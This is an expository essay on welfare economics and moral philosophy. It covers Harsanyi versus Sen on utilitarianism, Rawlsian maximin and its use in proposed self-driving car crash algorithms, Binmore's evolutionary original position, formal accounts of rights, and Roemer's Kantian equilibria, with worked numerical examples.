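Suppose a housing charity has two plans. Plan 1 gives Ann and Ben a small flat each. Plan 2 gives Ann a house and Ben a shared room. Ann is cautious. She is indifferent between the small flat and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the house and a 30 per cent chance of a hostel, her worst outcome. On a scale where the hostel is 0 and the house is 1, the flat therefore has a utility of 0.7. But suppose that the flat's welfare for her is only 0.49 on the same scale, and that Ben's utility and welfare are the same.

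| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum of utility | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Sum of welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The sum of utility favours Plan 1 and the sum of welfare favours Plan 2. Ann's welfare here is the square of her utility, so maximising the sum of utility means maximising Ben's welfare plus the square root of Ann's. This rule satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions, but it isn't utilitarianism, because a gain to Ann counts for less the better off she already is. Ann loses the house because she dislikes gambling, although neither plan involves a gamble.

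A simpler rescaling causes a separate problem. The unit of Ann's utility is arbitrary, so we can double her numbers. The sums become 1.9 for Plan 1 and 2.1 for Plan 2, which changes the preferred plan. Halving Ann's weight restores the original ranking, but the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should have been. An observer who counts Ann a thousand times as much as Ben meets all three conditions. Greaves accepts this criticism: even if utility does measure each person's welfare, Harsanyi's conditions yield only weighted utilitarianism. Equal weights require a further axiom of impartiality and a way of comparing people. The 0-to-1 scale from the musicians' case would supply a unit, but a person choosing between a house and the street would then count no more than a person choosing between two similar houses.

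The economist John Weymark sharpened Sen's objection in 1991. Expected utility theory starts from a ranking of gambles, which theorists represent by expected utilities for convenience. They could equally replace each person's utility u with 10 to the power u. Multiplying people's numbers, with the weights as exponents, would then give the same social ranking as adding the original utilities, so the addition may be only a convention for representing the ranking. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark granted that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it vindicated Harsanyi.

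Harsanyi never really answered. He complained that Sen wanted us to maximise a sum of utilities while refusing to call it utilitarian, which he called a "camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a character much like Harsanyi asks what welfare numbers could mean if they don't come from gambles. The other character answers that the numbers reflect his own views of people's welfare, which he reaches by introspection.

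Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that when utilitarians before the 1940s spoke of welfare or happiness, their words did not settle how large one difference in welfare was compared with another. Bentham's writings, for example, do not determine whether Ann's flat is worth 0.7 or 0.49. Harsanyi could therefore choose a precise scale, which is close to what Carnap called explication, and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale. On this account, his dispute with Sen is about the meaning of a word.

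Her reply weakens the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject. It is less successful against the housing case, because whether Ann should go without a house because she dislikes gambling is a moral question, whatever anyone means by "welfare". Harsanyi's best answer is that Ann's attitude to gambles is evidence of how much the house would add to her life. Sometimes it is, but a person can also turn down a good gamble only because waiting for the result would make her anxious.

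Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer Sen on his own terms. They begin with a traditional utilitarian who already has welfare numbers for everyone and ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of those numbers. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while obeying Harsanyi's conditions, and prove that the welfare numbers and the utilities must then be the same, except for the choice of zero point and unit.

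The housing example illustrates the proof. Three outcomes give Ann and Ben welfare of (1, 0), (0.49, 0.51) and (0.25, 0.75). Each total is 1, so the utilitarian is indifferent between them. If Ann's welfare is the square of her utility, her utilities are 1, 0.7 and 0.5, while Ben's equal his welfare. By the aggregation theorem, there must be weights a for Ann and b for Ben that give all three outcomes the same weighted sum of utility. Comparing the first outcome with the second gives a = 0.7a + 0.51b, so a is 1.7 times b. Comparing the first with the third gives a = 0.5a + 0.75b, so a is 1.5 times b. No weights satisfy both equations, so a utilitarian who obeys Harsanyi's conditions cannot hold that Ann's welfare is the square of her utility. The general proof also needs some technical assumptions, including enough variety in people's interests.

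A utilitarian can avoid this result by ranking gambles by expected total welfare. For Ann, the 70 per cent chance of a house has an expected welfare of 0.7 and the flat has 0.49, so this utilitarian would enter her in the gamble even if she slightly preferred the flat. That violates the Pareto condition, which requires respecting her preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that there are good reasons to doubt the Pareto condition under risk, and they claim only to have answered Sen, not to have shown that utilitarianism is true. But their result does imply that utilitarians who reject Harsanyi's numbers have to overrule some of people's own choices about risk.

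### Rawls's reasons and the maximin rule

In Rawls's original position, people choose the principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, talents or idea of a good life. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then accept the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. Economists quickly turned this into maximin, a rule for choice under uncertainty that selects the option whose worst outcome is best.

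The table gives annual incomes in thousands of pounds for three equal-sized groups in three possible societies. Utility is set to the square root of income because an extra pound matters less to a rich person.

| Society | Worst-off third | Middle third | Best-off third | Average income | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 36 | 225 | 90 | 8.0 |
| B | 16 | 81 | 144 | 80.3 | 8.3 |
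| C | 25 | 36 | 49 | 36.7 | 6.0 |

Average income is highest in A, average utility is highest in B, and maximin selects C. Maximin would still select C if the worst-off third in B received 24.9, or if the other two thirds in B became millionaires.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends an intermediate position between utilitarianism and Rawls. She keeps Harsanyi's framework but replaces expected utility with a theory that lets a rational chooser give extra weight to worse outcomes. The resulting view, which she calls relative prioritarianism, gives people more weight the lower they rank in their society. If the three groups, from worst-off to best-off, get weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, B still scores highest, with 6.6 against 5.6 for C and 5.3 for A. If the worst-off group gets 90 per cent of the weight and the middle group 8 per cent, C scores highest. So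 people who agree to choose behind a veil still have to decide how much caution is reasonable, and a formal model takes that decision as an input.

Harsanyi thought maximin was far too cautious. Someone who followed it in daily life, he wrote in 1975, could not fly to another city for a much better job, because the plane might crash. But Rawls did not recommend the rule for daily life. He thought it reasonable only when people have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with intolerable outcomes. A program that always applies maximin leaves out these conditions, and the choice between B and C does not meet the last two if 16,000 pounds buys a decent life and people care a good deal about having more.

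Other reasons disappear because a choice rule needs only one chooser, whereas Rawls's parties make an agreement with each other and must expect to be able to keep it wherever they end up. He called the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment. Someone who lands in the bottom third of A must accept an income of 9 so that others can have 225. In Harsanyi's model this is bad luck in a gamble worth taking, but the people at the bottom of a real society never took the gamble. The table also leaves out liberty. If C reached its incomes by abolishing elections, Rawls would reject it, but maximin applied to income would still select it.

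Rawls later warned against confusing the difference principle with the maximin rule and relied more on reciprocity, the idea that those who gain more should do so on terms that those who gain less can accept. Otsuka argues that even this version is too impersonal, since neither Rawls nor the utilitarians consider whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. Suppose Carla is in the bottom third of C, with 25. The table doesn't show whether she would have had 16 or 144 in B, and maximin gives the same answer in both cases. But C is harder to justify to her in particular if she would have had 144.

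### A Rawlsian algorithm for car crashes

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed maximin as a rule for self-driving cars that cannot avoid a collision. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben treats moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and claims that Rawls's theory leads to the best solution. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions summarizes the steps in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017). The program lists the people involved, the actions open to the car and each person's probability of survival under each action. It then finds the lowest probability for each action and chooses the action whose lowest probability is highest.

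In the blog's example, four pedestrians stumble into the road. The car can brake and hit them, or swerve and hit a wall.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The car brakes because 0.05 is more than 0.01, and it would do the same with forty pedestrians. But it would swerve if hitting the wall left the passenger a 0.05 chance of survival and hitting the pedestrians left each of them a 0.01 chance.

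Leben replies that any moral rule gives strange results if people follow it consistently, and that this result looks less strange from behind the veil. His own numbers undermine the second reply. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people has a 76 per cent chance of dying if the car brakes and a 21 per cent chance if it swerves. If everyone is also a passenger on some days and a pedestrian on others, in the same proportions, swerving gives each person a better chance of survival over a lifetime. A Rawlsian who applied maximin to people's prospects under a general policy would therefore choose to swerve, unlike Leben's program.

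The post *Towards Just AI Systems* points out that Rawlsian algorithms in general can satisfy the difference principle in each decision without satisfying it across the whole system. Suppose one decision offers Ann and Ben either (1, 9) or (2, 2), and another offers either (9, 1) or (2, 2). Maximin chooses (2, 2) both times and leaves each of them with 4, when each could have had 10. Rawls meant his principles for the main institutions of a society, where this problem is less likely to arise.

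In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's proposal. He argues from the Archimedean property, a standard condition on preferences between gambles. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some sufficiently small risk of C is worth taking to get A instead of B. Let A be a 0.99 chance of survival, B a 0.98 chance and C a 0.01 chance. A maximin chooser chooses a guaranteed B over A with a one-in-a-billion risk of C, because the worst case is then 0.98 instead of 0.01. This raises the chance of dying from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent.

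Keeling also doubts that a probability of survival is the kind of thing Rawls's parties distribute. They distribute primary goods, such as liberties and income, which people want whatever else they want. Survival may be one of these goods, but it isn't obvious that a 5 per cent chance of survival is.

How the program breaks ties determines whether the number of deaths matters. Suppose the car knew that braking would kill all four pedestrians and that swerving would kill only the passenger. The worst outcome is death in both cases, so Leben removes the tied value and compares the next-worst one. If the program removes one death at a time, braking still leaves three deaths and swerving leaves none, so the car swerves. This is the usual version of the rule, called leximin, and Keeling points out that with complete information it saves the greater number. If the program removes every death at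 once, only survivors remain on both sides, and the car picks at random between killing one person and killing four.

The survival table also omits how people come to be at risk. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. The car can brake and let the crash happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist to deflect the skid. He thinks braking is permissible, because ramming someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. But if each person in the crowd has a 0.05 chance of survival when the car brakes, and the motorcyclist has a 0.06 chance when the car rams him, Leben's program rams him. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) similarly objects that contractarian proposals ignore the difference between people already involved in an accident and people whom the car would have to bring into it.

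Other engineers have translated Rawls differently. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) includes a maximin principle that minimises the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) starts from Rawls's principles and concludes that expected harm should ideally be equal for all road users involved. Suppose one manoeuvre gives Ann a 10 per cent risk of death and Ben none, and another gives each of them a 30 per cent risk. Leben's rule selects the first manoeuvre. The trajectory planner's maximin principle ranks the two equally, because the greatest possible harm is death in both. Strict equality selects the second, which is worse for both people. Yet the Rawlsian principle quoted in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* allows inequalities that are to everyone's advantage.

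*Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* draws on a different part of Rawls's work, his view that in a democracy, answers to basic political questions must be acceptable to every reasonable citizen, whatever their religion or moral philosophy. On that view, a car company cannot justify maximin to the public just by showing that it follows from one moral theory, even Rawls's.

### Binmore's original position without authority

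None of these models explains why people would keep the agreement once the veil is lifted and some find they have done badly. The economist Ken Binmore started from this problem in *Natural Justice* (2005). He treated the original position as a device that evolved in human societies for choosing among equilibria. Since nobody gains by departing alone from an equilibrium, no authority has to force people to comply.

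Binmore used this idea to argue that people bargaining behind the veil reach a utilitarian result, as Harsanyi held, when an outside authority enforces their agreement, and a more egalitarian one, closer to Rawls, when none does. Suppose Ann and Ben agree behind the veil to toss a coin for a house, with a shared room for the loser, and Ben loses. He has to accept the room if the agreement is enforced, but otherwise he can demand that they go back behind the veil and toss again. Binmore also argued that social evolution gives the members of a society shared standards for comparing one person's utility with another's. That might explain why people in one society agree about who is worse off, but not whether they are right, since a caste society may have shared standards too.

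Lahno (2006), in *Making Sense of Categorical Imperatives*, asks whether such an explanation can show what is justified. Binmore held that "only hypothetical imperatives make any sense". A hypothetical imperative depends on what a person wants, while a categorical imperative applies whatever they want. Lahno argues that Binmore's own theory requires categorical imperatives, using Binmore's example of a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but risky.

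| | B plays dove | B plays hawk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plays dove | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A plays hawk | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both playing dove is an equilibrium, and so is both playing hawk. Dove is the better choice for A only if the chance that B plays dove is above two thirds. But B's choice depends in the same way on what B expects A to do, so neither can work out what to expect by reasoning about the other's reasoning. A norm of playing dove would solve the problem if people followed it. According to Lahno, it can't do so if everyone treats it only as advice about how to get what they want, because each would then follow it only if they expected the others to, which is the same problem again. For the norm to work, at least some people must play dove because they think it is right.

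Lahno is right that self-interested reasoning alone cannot select the equilibrium, but habit could do so without duty. If people in a village have played dove for years out of habit, a newcomer can see that the chance of meeting a dove is above two thirds and play dove purely out of self-interest. Driving on the same side of the road works in much the same way. Lahno has a better case with promises, where he follows David Hume. People first keep promises because nobody trusts a person who breaks them. Over time they come to approve of promise-keeping in general, and then they feel bound even when breaking a promise would benefit them. Without this sense of duty, Hume thought, people in a large society would often overlook their long-term interest in keeping the practice going.

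Even a complete explanation of this kind would leave open whether a norm is justified. Lahno writes that hatred may explain a murder but does not justify it. A norm that gives one ethnic group the worst jobs can also be an equilibrium, and Binmore's method could explain its survival as well as it explains fairness. Lahno still thinks such explanations should inform moral theory. In his view, moral philosophers look for principles that best fit people's considered judgments, so they need to know how people actually justify what they do.

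Binmore hoped to avoid the gap between "is" and "ought" by using only hypothetical imperatives, which seem to need only facts about means and ends. Lahno replies that "you ought to take the best means to your ends" is itself a norm that no set of facts implies. People follow such advice willingly because it gets them what they want, so they rarely ask what justifies it.

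## Is a right a ranking of outcomes or a choice of moves?

Harsanyi's critics objected to his Pareto condition for gambles. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even the simplest version of that condition, which few people had doubted, conflicts with a very small amount of personal liberty. This version involves no gambles and says only that one outcome is better than another if everybody prefers it.

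His example has a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One of them will read it, or neither will. The prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have the lewd man read it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would rather make the prude read it.

| | Prude | Lewd man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd man reads |
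| Worst | Lewd man reads | Nobody reads |

Sen placed three conditions on any rule that turns people's preferences into a ranking of outcomes for society:

- The rule must work whatever people prefer (unrestricted preferences).
- If everybody prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher (the Pareto principle).
- At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes, meaning that society must rank the pair as that person does (minimal liberty).

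It seems natural to let the prude choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and to give the lewd man the same choice about his own reading. The contradiction then follows in three steps.

1. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody reads" ranks above "prude reads".
2. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "lewd man reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
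3. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so "prude reads" ranks above "lewd man reads".

Each outcome now ranks below another one, so society has no best choice. The same problem can arise without the book. Suppose there are four outcomes, and Ann is decisive between x and y while Ben is decisive between z and w. From best to worst, Ann ranks them w, x, y, z, and Ben ranks them y, z, w, x. Society must then rank x above y because Ann does, and z above w because Ben does. Both of them also prefer y to z and w to x, which completes the cycle.

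The economists Hillinger and Lapham replied that liberalism has no general presumption in favour of free choice when the choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971) pointed out that liberalism would then require nothing beyond the Pareto principle. People need a liberal principle mostly when others object to what they read, wear or say. The same point counts against restricting the liberal principle to people who never mind what their neighbours do.

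The two men could also both be better off if they agreed that the prude would read the book and the lewd man would not. But somebody would have to check that the prude was reading it, and a liberal might not want anyone to monitor what another person reads.

### Rights before rankings

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that Sen had brought rights in at the wrong stage. On his view, people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society can then rank any options that remain. Rights limit the options society may choose from without ranking them. If the lewd man owns the book, he may read it, and nobody else may bring about a different outcome just because both men would prefer it.

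Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, find a related problem in the example. There is only one copy of the book, so the two men cannot each decide independently whether to read it, and somebody has to allocate it. Sen's framework suits a planner who knows everyone's preferences and picks an outcome. But people usually choose their clothes, practise a religion or criticise the government without a planner.

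In *Individual Rights Revisited*, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1991) proposed a formal alternative based on game forms. A game form is a game without payoffs. It lists the players, their possible moves and the outcome of each combination of moves, but not the players' preferences. On this account, a right consists of moves its holder may make and limits on what other people may do. Pattanaik and Xu describe a version that divides a player's available moves into permitted and forbidden ones whenever that player has to act. Ann's right to choose her religion permits her to join any of several faiths and forbids her employer to punish her for it. The forbidden moves stay in the game because people can violate rights. This preserves the "ought" better than a program that keeps a promise because it can do nothing else.

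### Two people and four shirts

Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, discusses a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard that distinguishes the two accounts. Ann and Ben each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to choose which to wear. Ann wants their shirts to match, and Ben wants them to differ. The detailed preferences below come from a variant by Gaertner and colleagues.

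| | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Both white | Ann white, Ben blue |
| Second | Both blue | Ann blue, Ben white |
| Third | Ann white, Ben blue | Both white |
| Worst | Ann blue, Ben white | Both blue |

Suppose a right to choose one's shirt means being decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in that shirt. Ann and Ben can each wear white or blue. Ann wants their shirts to match, and Ben wants them to differ. If the shirts match, Ben would rather change his, and if they differ, Ann would rather change hers, so society must reject all four outcomes. The contradiction does not use the Pareto principle, although this definition of a right gives each person more control than Sen's minimal liberty did.

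In the game form, Ann and Ben each take a shirt from the wardrobe. All four outcomes are compatible with their rights, so there is no contradiction.

The resulting game still has no equilibrium in definite choices, because in every outcome one of them would gain by changing. They have to randomise, and we need utilities, not just rankings, to work out how. If each person's outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, the only equilibrium has Ann wearing white half the time and Ben a quarter of the time. Peleg proves that with these conflicting wishes, every procedure that gives each person control over their own shirt, and no further power, has no equilibrium without randomising. Letting Ann see Ben's shirt before she dresses would restore an equilibrium, but she could then guarantee a match, which is more power than a right to choose her own shirt. The missing equilibrium makes it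 harder to predict what the two will wear, but it doesn't mean that either of them has lost a right.

Gaertner and colleagues used their variant to argue that Sen's definition also gives wrong verdicts. Suppose Ann and Ben know nothing about each other's preferences and each follows the maximin rule, so both wear white. Because Ann is wearing white, Ben would rather have worn blue. If he is decisive over that pair of outcomes, Sen's definition implies that society has violated his right, even though he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered.

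If Ann and Ben are both optimists and each aims for the best possible result, Ann wears white and Ben wears blue. Their preferences and the available shirts are the same as before, but the outcome is different, and again nobody has violated a right. Pattanaik and Xu observe that a rule that computes society's choice from preferences and available outcomes alone cannot allow for this difference.

A weaker version of Sen's definition, in which Ben is decisive only when the two outcomes are the only ones available, avoids the maximin problem. If Ann owns only a white shirt, and Ben knows it, he will wear blue and get the outcome he prefers. Pattanaik and Xu attribute the problem to the further assumption that an outcome society rejects in a choice between two must stay rejected when more outcomes are available. That may be a sensible demand on one planner, much like Nash's condition about removing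 irrelevant options, but there is no reason to expect several people who decide separately to meet it.

### What happens to the prude and the lewd man

Game forms do not remove the conflict between liberty and the Pareto principle. In this example, the lewd man and the prude each have a copy of the book. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, and his second priority is to read it himself. The prude most wants the lewd man not to read it, and his second priority is to avoid reading it himself. In each pair of payoffs, the lewd man's comes first.

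| | Prude reads | Prude does not read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lewd man does not read | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Lewd man reads | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the lewd man reads, the prude doesn't, and each gets 1, although both would prefer that only the prude read. Peleg generalizes this by showing that whenever two people can each block the same outcome, some preferences give the game an equilibrium that is not Pareto optimal.

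The game form does change the description of the problem, however. It removes the contradiction that Sen found in society's ranking, but two people who exercise their rights still reach an outcome neither likes. Nozick could accept that outcome, since he never promised that free people would do well by their own standards. Someone who thinks the Pareto principle is binding still has to decide whether to override the two people's choices.

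### Which moves should the rules permit?

Gaertner and colleagues had asked how society decides which moves a person may make. Sen answered in 1992 that the relation between the two accounts of rights depends on this question. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, quote his warning: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." To judge a list of permitted moves, we have to look at the reasons for it, and Sen thought those reasons involve outcomes.

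Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the question with a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. The smoker prefers smoking alone to smoking in company, and prefers either to not smoking. The non-smoker would most like to stay in clean air, but would rather leave than sit in smoke. If the train company lets the smoker decide, he smokes and the other passenger leaves. If smoking requires consent, the non-smoker refuses and the air stays clean. Both sets of rules are valid game forms. The company must decide whose interest matters more, just as somebody had to decide whether Luke and Matthew's leases allowed noise before Braithwaite could calculate anything.

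Suzumura helped develop the game-form account, and his proposal with Yoshihara combines it with a ranking. People first rank sets of rules together with the outcome each would lead to, so someone may prefer clean air that the smoker freely agreed to over clean air that the company imposed. Society uses these rankings to choose the rules, and people then play under them.

A defender of game forms can grant that outcomes help to justify the rules and still deny that a right is a ranking of outcomes. Parliament sets a speed limit to prevent deaths, but a driver who exceeds it on an empty road still breaks the law. This reply works only if we can always tell from the moves alone whether someone has violated a right, and Pattanaik and Xu give a case where the moves alone don't settle it.

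In an orthodox society, a new law permits women to leave home alone and forbids their husbands to punish them for it. Carla and Dora live in different households, but their husbands have the same payoffs.

| | Husband | Carla | Dora |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She stays at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| She goes out and he does not punish her | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| She goes out and he punishes her | 80 | 10 | 10 |

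Either husband would punish his wife if she went out, because punishing her would get him 80 instead of 60. Both women stay at home, so neither husband makes a forbidden move. But Dora stays only because she fears punishment, while Carla would stay anyway. Pattanaik and Xu conclude that Dora's husband has violated her right, and that Carla's husband has not, though he would if her preferences changed. We would find no violation in either case if we considered only the moves people actually make, and a violation in both if we also considered what they plan to do. To distinguish the cases, we need to know what the women want. We might doubt the verdict on Carla, since she may have stopped wanting to go out because she used to be punished for it.

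A further difficulty is that some rights depend on motives. An employer may fire Ann for laziness but not for being a Muslim, though the move is the same in both cases. Pattanaik and Xu consider forbidding whole plans instead of single moves. The employer may then plan to fire Ann whatever her religion, or to keep her whatever her religion, but may not plan to fire her only if she is a Muslim or only if she is a Hindu. They point out that we would still be judging the employer's motive, which we would infer from what the employer would have done if Ann had chosen a different religion. Other rights don't depend on motives. If Ben has lent Ann 50 dollars and may demand it back, she must pay when he asks, whatever reasons she might have for refusing.

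Each formal version keeps part of the ordinary idea of a right. Sen's version keeps the idea that rights should give people some control over how their lives turn out, and it lets a liberal compare that control with other goods. The game form keeps the duties of other people and the freedom to act, including the freedom to choose a shirt one later regrets. Someone must still use moral judgement to decide which matters are private in Sen's version and which moves are permitted in the game form. Neither version explains why anybody must respect the result.

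Suppose smoke drifts into the non-smoker's compartment from the next carriage, where smoking is allowed. Nobody has made a forbidden move, but the non-smoker is breathing smoke. The railway has failed to respect the passenger's right if that right protects the passenger's lungs, but not if it only forbids people to smoke in that compartment. Economists on both sides accepted Sen's theorem, and their dispute over how to write down a right was partly a moral one about what rights are supposed to protect.

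## Can Kant's universal law test be played as a game?

A player looking for a Nash equilibrium considers what would happen if they alone changed their choice, whereas someone applying Kant's universal law test considers a world in which everyone acts on the same maxim. The economist John Roemer turned a version of this test into a rule for playing games. Other economists had explained cooperation by adding altruism or a sense of fairness to people's preferences. Roemer (2012), in *Kantian optimization*, does not change those preferences, so his players can be entirely selfish. They also need less imagination than Harsanyi's observer or Rawls's parties, because they judge every outcome from their own position.

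The simplest version applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and the same payoffs. Each player asks which strategy they would most like everyone to use. In a simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone chooses the x that maximizes V(x, x, …, x), a player's payoff when everyone chooses x.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, a Kantian compares only the outcomes in which both players act alike. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so the Kantian cooperates, even though defecting while the other player cooperates would yield 5.

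Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, proves that every simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if the game is symmetric and strictly monotone and its strategies are numbers, such as hours of work. In a strictly monotone game, a player's payoff always rises when others choose higher numbers, as with gifts to a public park, or always falls, as with hours spent fishing on a shared lake. The proof for gifts to a park has three steps.

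1. Suppose that some unequal set of gifts is at least as good for everyone as the Kantian gift, and better for someone.
2. Take the person who gives most and raise everybody else's gift to the same amount. That person is now better off still.
3. All gifts are now equal, and this person prefers them to the Kantian gift. But the Kantian gift was the best equal gift, so the supposition was false.

For example, suppose two fishers on the lake each catch 12 − H fish an hour, where H is the total number of hours they both fish, and each would need 6 fish to make up for an hour's work. In the Nash equilibrium, each fishes for 2 hours and gains the equivalent of 16 − 12 = 4 fish. Two Kantians each fish for 1.5 hours and gain 13.5 − 9 = 4.5. But if only one is a Kantian and still fishes for 1.5 hours, the selfish fisher fishes for 2.25 hours and gains about 5.1, while the Kantian gains about 3.4.

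### A Kantian who defects one time in four

Now raise the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 8, and let the players randomise. If both cooperate with probability p, each can expect

3p² + 8p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 6p − 4p².

The expected payoff is largest, at 3.25, when p is 0.75. Always cooperating yields only 3. The Kantians defect a quarter of the time because the outcomes in which exactly one of them defects give them 4 each on average. The same happens in any prisoner's dilemma where the two payoffs from one-sided defection add up to more than twice the payoff from mutual cooperation.

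Roemer (2006) found in *Kantian Allocations* that the categorical imperative requires cooperation only if the rewards are large enough, and called this "perhaps a sobering thought for philosophical Kantians". In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, Roemer (2015) works out the exact conditions and grants that Kantian cooperation is not always what we would intuitively call ideal.

The result is a bigger problem for the model than for Kant. Suppose that cooperating means keeping a promise. Kant did not think that a larger temptation made a false promise any better. Roemer's rule compares only the player's payoffs, so its verdict changes when the temptation rises from 5 to 8. The players could also do better than by each cooperating with probability 0.75. If they tossed one coin to decide which of them would defect, each could expect 4. The theorem doesn't cover this arrangement because it assumes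 that they randomise separately.

Roemer also shows that a simple Kantian equilibrium is always a Nash equilibrium of a second game, in which every player tries to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Two such altruists could therefore also settle on 0.75. They have two other equilibria, which Roemer does not mention, where one player always cooperates and the other always defects, for a total payoff of 8 instead of 6.5. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) describes the link between Roemer's equilibria and Kant's own ideas as "quite loose" and suggests that they may embody rule utilitarianism instead. That reading fits the formula well, because in a symmetric game the rule that is best for me if everyone follows it is also the rule that is best for everyone.

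### The same change for different people

If some fishers are stronger than others, they will disagree about how long everyone should fish, and there is usually no simple Kantian equilibrium. Roemer solves this by comparing changes in effort instead of amounts. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, nobody would want to multiply everyone's effort by the same factor. A fisher who is tempted to stay out 10 per cent longer asks whether she would want everybody to stay out 10 per cent longer.

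Roemer proves that such an equilibrium is efficient when each fisher keeps their own catch, even compared with schemes that redistribute the fish. The proof requires everyone to do some fishing. If nobody fishes, multiplying their hours by any number still gives zero, so not fishing passes the test even if all the fishers are starving.

Hunters who share their catch equally need a different test. Roemer imagines a hunter who wants a two-hour nap, and asks whether the hunter would want everyone to take one. In an additive Kantian equilibrium, nobody would want everyone to work the same number of hours more or fewer. Roemer shows that this test suits equal sharing, just as the multiplicative test suits keeping one's own catch. He also shows that a continuous range of mixed sharing rules lies between the two, each with its own test.

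Suppose Ann and Ben each catch a kilo of meat an hour and split the total equally. For Ann, the effort of hunting for x hours is as bad as losing x²/8 kilos of meat. Ben tires sooner, so for him it is as bad as losing x²/4 kilos.

| Test | Ann's hours | Ben's hours | Ann's net gain | Ben's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone adds the same number of hours | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone multiplies their hours by the same factor | 3.41 | 2.41 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

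Adding hours produces the larger total, 3 against 2.91, but Ann does better under the other test. "What if everyone did the same?" can't be answered here until someone decides what counts as the same, and that decision affects who gains. Roemer offers the two tests as advice to communities that find them fair, and doesn't claim that people naturally think in either way.

### Where the counting starts

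The idle lake passes the multiplicative test only because we count hours from zero. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows that where we set zero also determines whether selfish people can exploit a Kantian.

Suppose two neighbours work on a shared garden. Each unit of work adds 1 to each neighbour's payoff, and doing x units subtracts x²/2 from the worker's own payoff. A selfish neighbour does 1 unit whatever the other does, so two selfish neighbours get 1.5 each. Two Kantians do 2 units each and get 2 each.

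A Kantian now meets a selfish neighbour, who does 1 unit. If the Kantian does x and both amounts are multiplied by a, the Kantian gets a(x + 1) − a²x²/2. The Kantian is content with x only if this payoff is highest when a = 1, which requires x + 1 = x², so x is about 1.62. The Kantian then gets 1.31, and the neighbour gets 2.12.

Sloev and Lianos then count only the work beyond what a selfish person would do anyway. On this scale the selfish neighbour does zero, which stays zero after any multiplication. The Kantian's question is now only about their own extra work, and the best amount is none, so both get 1.5. Two Kantians can still get 2 each if they settle on the better of their two equilibria. The other equilibrium exists because doing no extra work also passes the test.

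The same calculation works for a zero in between.

| Work counts from | Kantian's work | Kantian's payoff | Selfish neighbour's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.62 | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

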